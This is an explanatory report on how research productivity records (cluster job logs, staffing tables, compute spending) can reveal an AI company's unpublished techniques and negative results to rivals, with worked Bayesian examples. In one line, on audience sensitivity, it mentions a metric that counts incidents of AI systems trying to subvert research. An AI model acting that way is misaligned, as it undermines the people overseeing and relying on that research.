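# Leakage of algorithmic secrets through AI research productivity data

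## What are research productivity records, and what is an algorithmic secret?

Research productivity records are an AI company's internal data on how fast its research gets done. They cover which experiments staff ran and finished, how much computing power (compute) these took, how many hours people spent on them, and how much of the work AI systems did. Such records matter to outsiders because the leading AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, and nobody outside can say how much this speeds up the work. Measuring this uplift, the increase in research output or speed due to AI tools, takes detailed knowledge of what the researchers did, how long they needed and what resulted. A person with that knowledge also knows a good deal about the research itself, including techniques the company has never published.

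*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where this conflict came up. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held the workshop with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, give detailed and repeatable scores but leave out real working conditions. Data from inside the companies reflect real use but "may reveal proprietary information". For example, one indicator from the workshop compares the compute used for human-designed experiments with the compute used for AI-designed ones. To calculate it, someone has to sort the company's experiments by whether a human or an AI designed them and how much compute they used. That list shows what the company has been trying, even though the indicator itself is a single number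 that looks harmless.

### What an experiment leaves behind

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An idea starts as text, perhaps a proposal, a message to a colleague or a question to an AI assistant. Researchers write code to turn the idea into an experiment, and when they merge the code (add it to the company's shared codebase), the system stores the author, the date and the change.

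Language model developers start with small runs, using small models to predict how large ones will behave, a practice *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls "ubiquitous". Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure in detail for a model whose weights the company makes openly available. The team tests every proposed change to the pretraining recipe on a series of models of increasing size, from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The full model has about 23 billion parameters active at a time.

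The team first trains a model of each size with the existing recipe and fits a curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute, L is the loss (the model's error on data that it did not train on), and a, b and c are constants. b is negative, so loss falls towards the floor c as compute grows. The team then trains models of the same sizes with the change. If the changed model reaches a certain loss with 100 units of compute and, according to the fitted curve, the old recipe would need 120, the change has a compute efficiency of 1.2. Reflection treats anything within 5 per cent of 1 as noise. A change passes if it improves efficiency reliably across the sizes without making training unstable or hurting test scores. The team periodically trains the next-largest model with many changes combined to find out how they interact.

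Testing one idea therefore leaves a series of increasingly large jobs in the cluster's log, each with a start and end time, a number of machines and usually a label that somebody typed. A single project can produce many of these jobs. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 family of models, describes a set of five small models, from 500 million to 8 billion parameters, on which the developers try new ideas using about 1 per cent of the compute needed for full training. The groundwork took nearly a thousand experiments on training settings, and a study of architecture covered more than 300 models. Both teams publish their methods. Companies that keep their methods secret may organise the work differently, but they have the same financial reason to start small.

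A research direction is a line of experiments that pursues one idea. When a direction fails, the jobs stop and the company has a negative result, which is the knowledge that it tried the idea without success. Reflection, for instance, reported that it tried two other ways of stabilizing its model's attention layers and that both worked less well than the one it kept. A more secretive company would have left those results out of its report, but the jobs would still be in its log.

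*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that small runs are informative but only partly predict what happens at large scale, so a developer still has to pay for large runs, which leave the most records. Reflection's pretraining run used 6,144 GPUs (the processors that do the training) for 21.9 days. Its later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. Reflection's scheduler ranks all workloads competing for such machines in one strict order of priority, so anyone who can see the queue can see what the company values most. Engineers also validate launches at reduced scale, record failures in a shared logbook, and keep the run's code in a release branch, to which they add selected fixes. Reflection reports that the pretraining run recovered from interruptions 103 times, and that a relaunch with the accumulated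 fixes raised the share of time spent on useful work from 73.2 to 92.3 per cent. That share is a measure of speed, and an engineer who can read the release branch can also see which fixes raised it.

Other records concern people and money. Chan and colleagues point out that personnel departments already hold staff numbers by role and salary, and that finance departments track research spending for budgets and tax. Recording how researchers divide their time would require new software and a way to address privacy objections. Decisions also produce records. A large training run needs a sign-off, and Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a short survey to it on how far AI shaped the decision. General staff surveys are the easiest to run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.5 "could completely automate a junior ML researcher".

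### What counts as an algorithmic secret

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. This definition draws on *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights", which covers both an idea and its working implementation. The term excludes model weights (the parameters a model has learned), raw datasets and compute. It also excludes public knowledge about machine learning, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

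RAND sorts insights into three categories according to where they enter a model's life:

- Pretraining and training-time insights improve the model before or during its main training. They include new architectures, training algorithms, ways of cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which relate performance to compute, model size and data.
- Post-training insights improve a finished base model, typically at low cost. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
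- Inference and deployment insights make a trained model faster, cheaper or more capable in use, for example by storing its parameters at lower precision or by prompting it better.

These categories overlap. Mixture-of-experts, a design in which each piece of input passes through only a few of a model's many sub-networks, appears under both training and deployment. The amount of compute a technique needs probably matters more for leakage than its category, since a post-training technique that needs little compute can succeed without a booking large enough to notice.

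According to RAND, how hard a secret is to keep depends on four properties. Complexity and size determine how easily one person could memorise the secret or carry it off. Access refers to who needs the secret to do their job, and each additional person adds to the risk. Medium and location (code, a design document, a slide deck, somebody's head) determine which methods of theft could work. Observability is how much outsiders can infer about the secret from a system's behaviour or other external signals. RAND adds two properties that affect a secret's value to an adversary. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life is how long it keeps its value before others discover it or something better replaces it, which can be weeks or years.

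Algorithmic secrets vary widely in size. RAND's examples include the prompt "let's think step by step", which can change how some language models behave without further training. Before it was published, anyone who overheard it would have had the whole secret. At the other extreme is a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, and someone who heard about it would still have to build it. But a secret's size is a poor guide to its value. RAND sees no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in its expert workshop said that something as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

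Research productivity records mainly change how observable an algorithmic secret is. RAND gives a subtle training trick with no obvious signature as an example of a secret that is virtually invisible from outside. Such a trick can be undetectable in the finished model but easy to see in the job log, which shows a series of small runs before a large compute booking. Sharing the log also widens access, because each official or auditor who reads it could leak it.

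Negative results fit RAND's definition of an algorithmic secret, although its appendix of examples lists methods that worked. RAND intends the definition to cover any know-how that could meaningfully speed up someone else's progress, and a rival who learns that an idea failed can skip the experiments.

### How sensitive each measure is

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and rate the sensitivity of each. Seven of the metrics relate to algorithmic secrets.

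| Metric | Sensitivity | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute across activities | High | Shows resources relative to competitors, and research productivity |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | High | Likely exposes internal decision-making and strategy |
| Headcount and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Team objectives could expose research strategy; salaries could cause criticism and friction |
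| Compute as a share of research spending (capital share) | Moderate | Shows the basic structure of spending, without specific techniques |
| Researchers' time allocation | Low to moderate | Shows workflows and what AI automates well; more sensitive in fine detail |
| Yearly gains in compute efficiency | Low to moderate | Shows who leads and who lags; less sensitive as an industry-wide figure |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Low | Subjective answers, with little competitive intelligence in them |

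These ratings are the authors' judgment, not measurements. The paper reports no trial in which a reader tried to recover a technique from the figures. The ratings also mix different harms. Headcount's rating is based partly on the embarrassment that salaries could cause, although a pay scale would not reveal a training method to a rival.

How much a productivity record reveals about algorithmic secrets depends largely on its level of detail. The efficiency metric in the table is a single yearly percentage for a company or for the whole industry. Reflection calculates compute efficiency for every change it tests, and a rival with that list would know which ideas improved efficiency and by how much. The "low to moderate" rating applies only to the yearly figure, not to the records a company would use to calculate it.

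Safer metrics also tend to be less useful. Surveys are rated low risk because their answers are subjective, which also makes them weak evidence of uplift. Compute distribution and AI use in high-stakes decisions are both rated high risk, yet both are on Chan and colleagues' short list of promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments. Compute efficiency comes closest to an exception because it tracks progress directly at modest risk, but a gain in efficiency does not show whether AI tools caused it.

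### Four readers of the same data

Whether a figure is safe to share depends on who reads it. Competitors can read anything a company publishes, so the company has to judge a public figure by what its best-equipped competitor could do with it. A figure can also do more harm if the public sees it than if a competitor does. Chan and colleagues rate the number of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research as moderately to highly sensitive, partly because publicity could undermine confidence in the company's products. A competitor would learn little about training methods from the count alone.

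Companies can share more with governments in confidence. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier arrangement in which the government receives detailed and sensitive information and everyone else receives more general reporting. Companies worry less that a government will copy their work than that it will regulate them, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how far they have automated for fear of intervention. Self-reported figures therefore need checking.

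An auditor is an outside person or body with access to internal records to check claims about them. Auditors often need the individual entries, because a total alone doesn't show whether the company counted correctly. They must also understand AI research well enough to judge whether a speed-up is real, and someone who does may well recognise a good idea in a job log. The company then relies on that person to keep the idea secret, including in later employment.

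A rival AI company would read productivity records to learn the techniques behind the work. RAND stresses that a stolen insight is most valuable to a recipient with the compute, data and engineers to act on it. A rival has all of these, and has run many similar experiments. A job label or a jump in compute that means nothing to a journalist or a civil servant may be enough for a rival's research lead to identify a technique, because they know which ideas the field is discussing and which have already failed at their own company.

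## What can a rival infer from records of research speed?

A rival can use a table of staff time and completed experiments to work out which ideas a company is backing and which it has dropped, even if the table doesn't describe any training methods. A detailed job log can also help the rival guess what the ideas are. The invented records below describe a small AI company with four research directions, A to D, over two quarters.

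### The invented records

| Direction | Researcher-weeks, Q1 | Researcher-weeks, Q2 | Experiments per researcher-week, Q1 | Experiments per researcher-week, Q2 | Completed, Q1 | Completed, Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1.1 | 40 | 44 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 30 | 11 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 3 | 3.3 | 60 | 132 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.98 | 140 | 198 |

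A researcher-week is one person's work for one week, so 100 researcher-weeks in a 13-week quarter is the work of about eight people. The company divides compute in the same proportions as staff time, so C gets 20 per cent of the compute in quarter 1 and 40 per cent in quarter 2. Suppose the company publishes the table to show that AI tools have sped up its research. Every direction completes 10 per cent more experiments per researcher-week in quarter 2, but the total rises by 41 per cent because staff also moved to C, where experiments are quick.

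That movement of staff makes uplift harder to measure, because headcount and time allocation can change without any change in automation. Chan and colleagues list strategic pivots and shifting company priorities among the possible causes, and a rival wants to know about those pivots.

### What staffing and compute suggest

C's staffing doubles with a gain of 20 researcher-weeks, while B loses 20 and the company's total stays at 100. The company seems to have moved people from idea B to idea C. Managers often make such moves when early results favour the idea gaining staff, so a rival would read C's growth as a sign of success.

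How strong a sign it is depends on how often the company expands directions that fail. Suppose that directions like C have a 20 per cent chance of working, and that the company doubles the staff on 80 per cent of the directions that work and 10 per cent of those that fail. Out of 100 such directions, 20 work and the company expands 16 of them. The other 80 fail and the company expands 8 of them. That makes 24 expanded directions, of which 16 work, so the doubling raises the chance that C works from 20 to 67 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

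P(works | doubled) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

If the staffing does not double, a rival can also infer that the direction probably does not work. Of the 76 directions where staffing does not double, only 4 work, or about 5 per cent.

These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. A company that adds staff to rescue struggling projects might double the staff on 30 per cent of the projects that fail, and the same observation would then give C only a 40 per cent chance of success. A rival does not know the true rates, but it can guess them from its own habits or from what the company's former employees say about how managers there make decisions. The team in the example is also small. Since 20 researcher-weeks is the work of one and a half people, a resignation on B and a new hire on C could produce the same figures.

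The cut to B, from 30 researcher-weeks to 10, suggests a negative result. It is weaker evidence than the doubling of C, partly because most directions fail and the rival already expected B to fail. A successful direction can also lose its staff, when the researchers hand a working method to engineers and move on. If the company makes a cut this deep after 60 per cent of failures and 30 per cent of successes, and each direction has the same 20 per cent chance of success, it cuts 48 failed directions and 6 successful ones out of every 100. The cut then raises the chance that B failed from 80 to 89 per cent.

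A fall in compute is ambiguous even when staff numbers do not fall. Chan and colleagues point out that a breakthrough in efficiency can mean the same activity needs less compute. A true negative result shows only that this company could not make B work, perhaps because of a bug, so a rival that abandons B on this evidence may be making a mistake. The information can still be valuable, and US trade secret law can protect it.

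The table also contains a clue to what C is. In quarter 1, C completes 60 experiments with 20 per cent of the compute, while A completes 40 with 40 per cent. Each experiment in C therefore uses a third as much compute as one in A, and a third as much staff time. A rival could tentatively rule out ideas that need a long training run for every test and look at ones that can be tested quickly, such as new ways of fine-tuning or prompting a finished model. This could be wrong too, because C might be a new architecture that the team is still testing on very small models.

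The invented table gives compute only as proportions. Absolute amounts would help a rival estimate the price of catching up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that disclosing the compute used to build a flagship model could help competitors and geopolitical rivals work out how much they would have to invest to replicate it. According to Chan and colleagues, many leading companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

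### What the job log adds

A job log breaks the totals down into individual runs, as published logs from real clusters do. A rival can look for several patterns in the log.

One revealing pattern is a series of ever larger runs, like the series that Reflection AI trains to test each change. Suppose C's log for quarter 2 contains five runs, each with four times the compute of the one before. A team that doubles both model size and training data at each step would need about that much more compute, because training compute grows roughly with the product of the two. The rival can conclude that the team is testing how C works at scale and can see how far the test has got, but can't tell from these runs alone what C is. If the runs stop after the third, C probably helped less as the models grew. If a run fifty times larger follows the fifth, C probably passed the test.

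A doubling in staff followed by a very large run may be two pieces of evidence that C works. The doubling multiplies the odds by 8 (80 per cent divided by 10 per cent), from 1:4 to 2:1. If, among expanded directions, a very large run is five times as likely to follow for one that works as for one that fails, the run raises the odds to 10:1, a probability of about 91 per cent. But if the company doubles the staff to prepare for the run, both clues come from one decision, and a rival that multiplies them counts the same evidence twice.

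The number, length and timing of jobs can indicate the training method. Pretraining usually appears as one long job on many machines that work in step. Many short generation jobs running alongside one long, synchronous training job suggest reinforcement learning, because the model must produce attempts before it can learn from them. If the generation jobs all finish before the training job starts, the company may instead be using one model to write training data for another.

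Chan and colleagues suggest automating this sorting. Their metric for compute distribution requires a company to break down its compute use by activity, such as pretraining, post-training, evaluation and internal use of AI agents. They propose one classifier to tag the jobs that staff submit to a cluster and another to tag internal agent or chat logs. If software can sort the jobs for a regulator, a rival with the same log could probably build its own.

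Dates let a rival combine the log with public information. Outsiders can already gather headcount and hiring trends from sources such as LinkedIn, as Chan and colleagues note. If the company hired a specialist in model compression a month before C's staff doubled, C may well concern compression. Later product launches may also help outsiders understand records that they could not interpret at publication. If the company releases a noticeably faster model three months after C's largest run, the rival can make a good guess at what C was, then go back through the older records to see how long the work took and what the company dropped at the same time.

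A rival doesn't need to infer any of this if the log contains descriptive names. From a job label such as "moe-router-no-aux-loss", a rival's researcher could tell that the model is a mixture-of-experts design, that the experiment concerns the router (the part that decides which sub-networks process each input), and that the team has removed an extra penalty from the router's training. In their RAND security framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues replace descriptive names with codewords at the third of five levels and above. In their worked example, the training team is called ALPINE and the data team SUMMIT.

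Codewords hide the subject of a project but not its size. The letters A to D in the invented records are codewords, and the probability calculation for C doesn't require knowing what C is. A rival can also follow a project over time if its codeword stays the same from one quarter to the next.

AI agents produce a great deal of free text, which is harder to disguise than a project name. Chan and colleagues count this as a benefit for oversight, because agents' logs and written reasoning make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. But the same text can contain the research idea in plain words. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in research shared between institutions, lists agent messages, tool calls (an agent's requests to other software) and the sequence of jobs as places where others could observe an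 institution's research strategy, meaning the hypotheses, variables or ranges of settings it is exploring. The paper says the institution could lose scientific priority or competitive advantage as a result. An auditor may need to read these same messages to learn how much of an experiment an AI system designed.

### What the information saves a rival

Suppose a rival has ten candidate ideas, each equally likely to be the one that works, and tests them one at a time. It needs (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 tests on average to find the one that works. If it learns which idea works, it needs only one test to confirm it, which saves 4.5 tests on average. If it learns only that a particular idea fails, nine candidates remain and the search takes 5 tests on average, which saves 0.5.

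If one of n candidate ideas works, learning which one saves a rival (n − 1)/2 tests on average, while learning that one particular idea fails saves half a test, however many candidates there are. Successes are therefore more valuable to a rival than failures, especially in a field with many plausible ideas. But knowing enough failures can also reveal the success, as when nine of ten candidates have been ruled out, and a company's full log probably contains many more failures than successes.

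An uncertain clue can still shorten the rival's search. If the evidence gives one candidate a two-thirds chance and splits the remaining third evenly among the other nine, the rival tests the favourite first. Two times in three, it needs only that test. Otherwise it needs another 5 on average. The expected search is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 6, or about 2.7 tests, so the clue saves about 2.8 of the 4.5 tests that a certain clue would save.

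If each test takes about 1 per cent of the compute of full training, as the Ling 2.0 developers' tests did, 4.5 tests take less than 5 per cent of the compute of one training run. The time saved may matter more, unless the rival has enough staff and machines to test all ten ideas at once.

Some failures take much more compute to discover, because small runs only partly predict what happens at large scale. Suppose one of the ten candidates takes 20 times as much compute to test as each of the others. A sensible rival would test it last, and the average search would use as much compute as 7.4 small tests. If the rival learns that this candidate fails, the average drops to 5. That saves 2.4 small tests, compared with 0.5 when all ten candidates take the same compute to test. The failures most worth hiding are therefore probably those that a company found only after a large run.

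### A label is not a recipe

These calculations assume that a rival can turn what it learns into a working method, which it often can't do, at least not quickly. Suppose the log shows that a direction called "FP8 training" succeeded. FP8 stores numbers in 8 bits, which saves memory and speeds up training but makes training harder to keep stable. The rival would know what to try but would still have to solve the stability problem, which may have taken most of the original team's time.

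Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar distinction in their worked example. At the third security level, a researcher on the data team may see a summary of how a secret recipe's efficiency varies with the training data, but not the recipe's techniques or settings. They evidently consider the summary much less sensitive, although the reader in the example is a colleague and not a competitor. Using even a complete recipe requires compute, data and engineers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without these could sell the recipe to someone who has them.

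Some evidence suggests that working detail spreads through people. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that leading developers had become reluctant to share even basic facts such as architecture and compute, and that improvements in compute efficiency were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Hiring would matter less if labels were enough. But this observation was a footnote about the industry in 2023, when developers were withholding labels as well as working detail.

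The objection is weaker for compact ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include decoupled weight decay among their examples of published techniques. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, and the decoupled version does this separately from the step's main adjustment. A competent engineer could probably implement it from the name alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has claimed that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. He was asking for government help against Chinese espionage, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger. A job label also contains less than a few lines of code, although an expert who knows the topic may be able to work out the code.

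Some secrets are numbers that a detailed productivity record would include anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count discoveries about how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data as algorithmic insights. A language model's training compute is commonly approximated as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text that the model trains on. If the secret is the ratio of tokens to parameters, a rival needs only a log of the model's size and training compute to calculate it. For example, a run with 10 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10²² operations used about 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

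Even a bare label can change what a rival decides to attempt. Suppose a project like C would cost a rival 1 unit of money and return 3 if it works. If the label raises the rival's estimate of the chance of success from 20 to 67 per cent, the expected return rises from 0.6 to about 2, and the project becomes worth starting. The rival still has to do all the research, but without the label it would have skipped the project. The search calculation leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the rival was going to look for the winner anyway.

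### Reasoning models as a test case

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, may be a real example of a rival following a known success. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, along with a paper describing its training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as a concept that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer, and report that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 performed competitively with leading US models on several benchmarks.

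The four-month gap is consistent with the idea that a public success can redirect a competitor, but it doesn't prove it, because DeepSeek may have started working on reasoning before o1 appeared. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said DeepSeek fit an existing trend in which the cost of a given level of model intelligence falls about fourfold a year. He also called it the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading US developers. If he is right, a capable team might have built something like R1 without o1 as a guide. Amodei is not a neutral source, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips.

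DeepSeek's case does support the claim that a follower needs resources. The company reported spending $5.6 million on compute for V3's final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

The o1 case is weaker evidence about productivity records, because o1 was a public product. Competitors could use it, study its answers and read OpenAI's description of it, and a job log offers none of this. But a log could point a rival to a promising direction months before launch, when the staff doubled, and it would also contain the failures, which a finished product does not show.

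No published study appears to have measured how much of a company's research a rival could reconstruct from its productivity records. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the impact of stealing particular insights. Computer scientists have studied related attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* argues that such attacks target the wrong unit, because an institution may need to protect its whole research strategy rather than a single record.

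A company could directly test what a rival could infer by using old records from a period whose secrets have since become public. It would give the records to outside researchers who don't know what was later revealed, and ask them which research directions succeeded and what each one was. It would then compare their answers with those of a similar group who had seen only the public information of the time.

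## What have published records given away so far?

No company appears to have run such a test, but several have published parts of their records, and outsiders have used them to infer things the companies never stated. The most detailed releases are two cluster logs, from 2011 and 2023. The leading AI companies have recently published a few selected figures about their own research.

### Google's cluster log of 2011

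In November 2011 Google released a log, or trace, of 29 days of jobs on a cluster of about 11,000 machines. Google wanted academics, who have no systems of that size, to study how to schedule work on one. The cluster ran Google's services and batch jobs, not AI research, but the log had much the same columns as a research job log. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, 2012) explains what information Google hid and why.

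They worried mainly that a competitor could learn about unreleased products, the hardware Google was buying or the total size of its computing fleet. Personal privacy concerned them less, because the log contained little about customers. They also worried about performance figures, which give competitors a target. Google had once reported that its software completed a standard sorting test in 68 seconds, and Yahoo's engineers roughly matched that time a year later. Such a figure doesn't reveal the method, but it shows that a goal is practical, which helps a competitor decide where to put its engineers.

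| Data in the log | What Google did to it | What readers could still see |
|---|---|---|
| Job and user names | Replaced each name with a keyed hash, a code that nobody can link to the name without a secret key | Which jobs had the same name or user |
| Priorities and software versions | Replaced the values with whole numbers in the same order | Which priority was higher, which version newer |
| Processor and memory sizes and use | Divided them by the capacity of the largest machine and limited the precision | Ratios between jobs and machines |
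| Times, and processor cycles per instruction | Left them unchanged | Everything |

Google addressed its most difficult competitive concerns by choosing which data to release. It published data from only one cluster so that nobody could calculate the size of its fleet. It picked an older cluster without unusual hardware, where no especially sensitive service, such as ad serving, dominated the workload.

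Reiss and colleagues expected readers to undo some of the masking. Many programs use exactly one processor core at full capacity, so a chart of processor use has a spike at whatever number stands for one core. If the spike is at 0.05, the largest machine must have 20 cores. In Google's data, the spike was still visible when they rounded use to the nearest fifth of a core. Any random noise added to hide it would have needed to be large, because a reader can average noise out over similar tasks in the same job. They released the rescaled figures anyway, knowing that rescaling processor use probably wouldn't work.

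Dates in the log could also reveal what a hashed name stood for. If one job has a burst of abnormal terminations during a publicly reported Gmail outage, a reader can tell that the job is Gmail.

Google's treatment would hide very little in the invented records. Dividing every staffing figure by the largest, 40 researcher-weeks, leaves C rising from 0.5 to 1 and B falling from 0.75 to 0.25. The rival's estimate of C's chances stays the same because it depends only on the doubling. A rival who learns from LinkedIn that the company has about eight researchers can also work out that 1 stands for roughly 40 researcher-weeks. Google was mostly protecting names and hardware, but a research company often needs to protect the pattern of effort. Google's methods deliberately preserve patterns because researchers who study scheduling need them. For the same reason, Google gave a job the same code each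 time it ran, so in a research log the code would work like a codeword that never changes.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's log of 2023

A later log is much closer to a research productivity record. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) analyses six months of work, from March to August 2023, on two clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The clusters, Seren and Kalos, had 4,704 GPUs in total and were used only to develop language models. For about 1.1 million jobs, the scheduler recorded the submission, start and end times, the machines requested, the working directory, and whether the job completed, failed or was cancelled. Monitors also took hardware readings every 15 seconds. The laboratory published traces from this work.

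The researchers sorted the jobs into types by the division that ran them and by details such as job names. In Kalos, pretraining made up 3.2 per cent of the jobs and used 94.0 per cent of the GPU time. Evaluation, which tests a model's performance, made up 92.9 per cent of the jobs and used 0.8 per cent of the GPU time. The average pretraining job used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job. Pretraining jobs often needed more than 100 GPUs and evaluation jobs typically needed fewer than four, so a reader could tell most of them apart without seeing any names. This supports the idea that software could sort a company's jobs for a regulator or a rival.

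In 2023, a competitor could have learned that the laboratory was exploring multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text, and had not yet scaled them up. Only Seren ran fine-tuning and multimodal jobs, and the multimodal jobs used smaller models "for exploration purposes".

Hu and colleagues also used the logs to reconstruct the progress of two large training runs from the start, end and training step of each submission. The first, an early attempt at a 104-billion-parameter model, lost much of its progress whenever the team had to restart it. The second, a 123-billion-parameter model trained a month later, ran more steadily because the team saved its state more often and had improved the software. A competitor with only the logs could have seen that the second run lost less work, and perhaps guessed why.

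Temperature can also hint at an efficiency gain. The server room warmed by about 5°C when the laboratory trained models with 7 billion parameters, and some GPUs overheated. The authors attribute this largely to very efficient communication between the GPUs, which left them almost no idle time. They think the weather may also have contributed, because most of these jobs ran in July 2023, the hottest month on record.

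The log contains much less information about negative results. About 40 per cent of jobs failed, but this means that they crashed, mostly because of programming errors and user mistakes such as a missing file. An experiment that disproves an idea normally runs to the end and counts as completed, so a rival that took "failed" to mean that the idea had failed would be badly misled. Cancelled runs might be more informative, since somebody may have looked at the results and decided to stop.

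The same problem affects anyone who uses such a log to measure research speed. Most of the completed jobs in Kalos were evaluations. If the laboratory had begun to test each model twice as often, the number of completed jobs would have nearly doubled, even if researchers had tried no more ideas.

Publishing the Shanghai log probably did the laboratory little harm, because the laboratory also released its models and training software. The log is therefore better evidence of what such records can contain than of what a secretive company would lose by releasing one.

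Later datasets do not obviously reveal more. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites public workload traces from 2020 to 2024, including the Shanghai trace. Others it cites, such as Microsoft's 2023 trace and BurstGPT (2024), record the serving of models to users, not their development. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) records GPU power draw over time during AI work. Power readings can help distinguish a busy machine from an idle one, but they contain no project names or staff time.

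### What spending totals reveal

Outsiders can learn something about a company's research without seeing its logs. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how OpenAI divided its computing budget. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The reports also gave $1 billion as one year's share of research compute costs that the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Since outsiders did not know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, Epoch combined the two into $5 billion for research and development.

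Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $350 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million, and using all the high values gives nearly $1.2 billion.

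All the final runs together came to about $500 million, or roughly 10 per cent of research and development compute. The guess about accounting has a modest effect on this share, which rises to about 12 per cent if research compute for 2024 was $1 billion instead of $2 billion, and falls to about 8 per cent if it was $3 billion. The underlying figures are a bigger weakness, because they came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which used projections for the last months of the year.

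OpenAI apparently spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on its final training runs. Testing ten ideas takes only a tenth of a training run's compute if each test takes 1 per cent, so OpenAI must have run a great many tests, or some very large ones. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, argue that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. The nine-to-one ratio is an upper limit on that saving, because the other spending also included generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

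Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. If followers can skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their compute than they do at OpenAI. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million in compute spending, which fits the prediction, and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million, which doesn't clearly fit it. MiniMax's result depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, although that figure is too low because it still counts the research that went into them. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

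Spending totals can therefore show roughly how much a company searches, but not where. A rival who saw them would learn what the exploration cost but would still have to do all of it.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) presented internal evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development. On 17 September 2026 the company published three measurements of the pace of development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

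The best-known published record is the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), it uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

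Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including staff chat messages on Slack. Those messages presumably state research ideas outright, but the published percentage reveals none of them. A rival could still use the percentage as a target, as Yahoo could use Google's sorting time. A company that doubted whether agents could do serious research might invest more in them after reading that Claude leads a quarter of the work at Anthropic.

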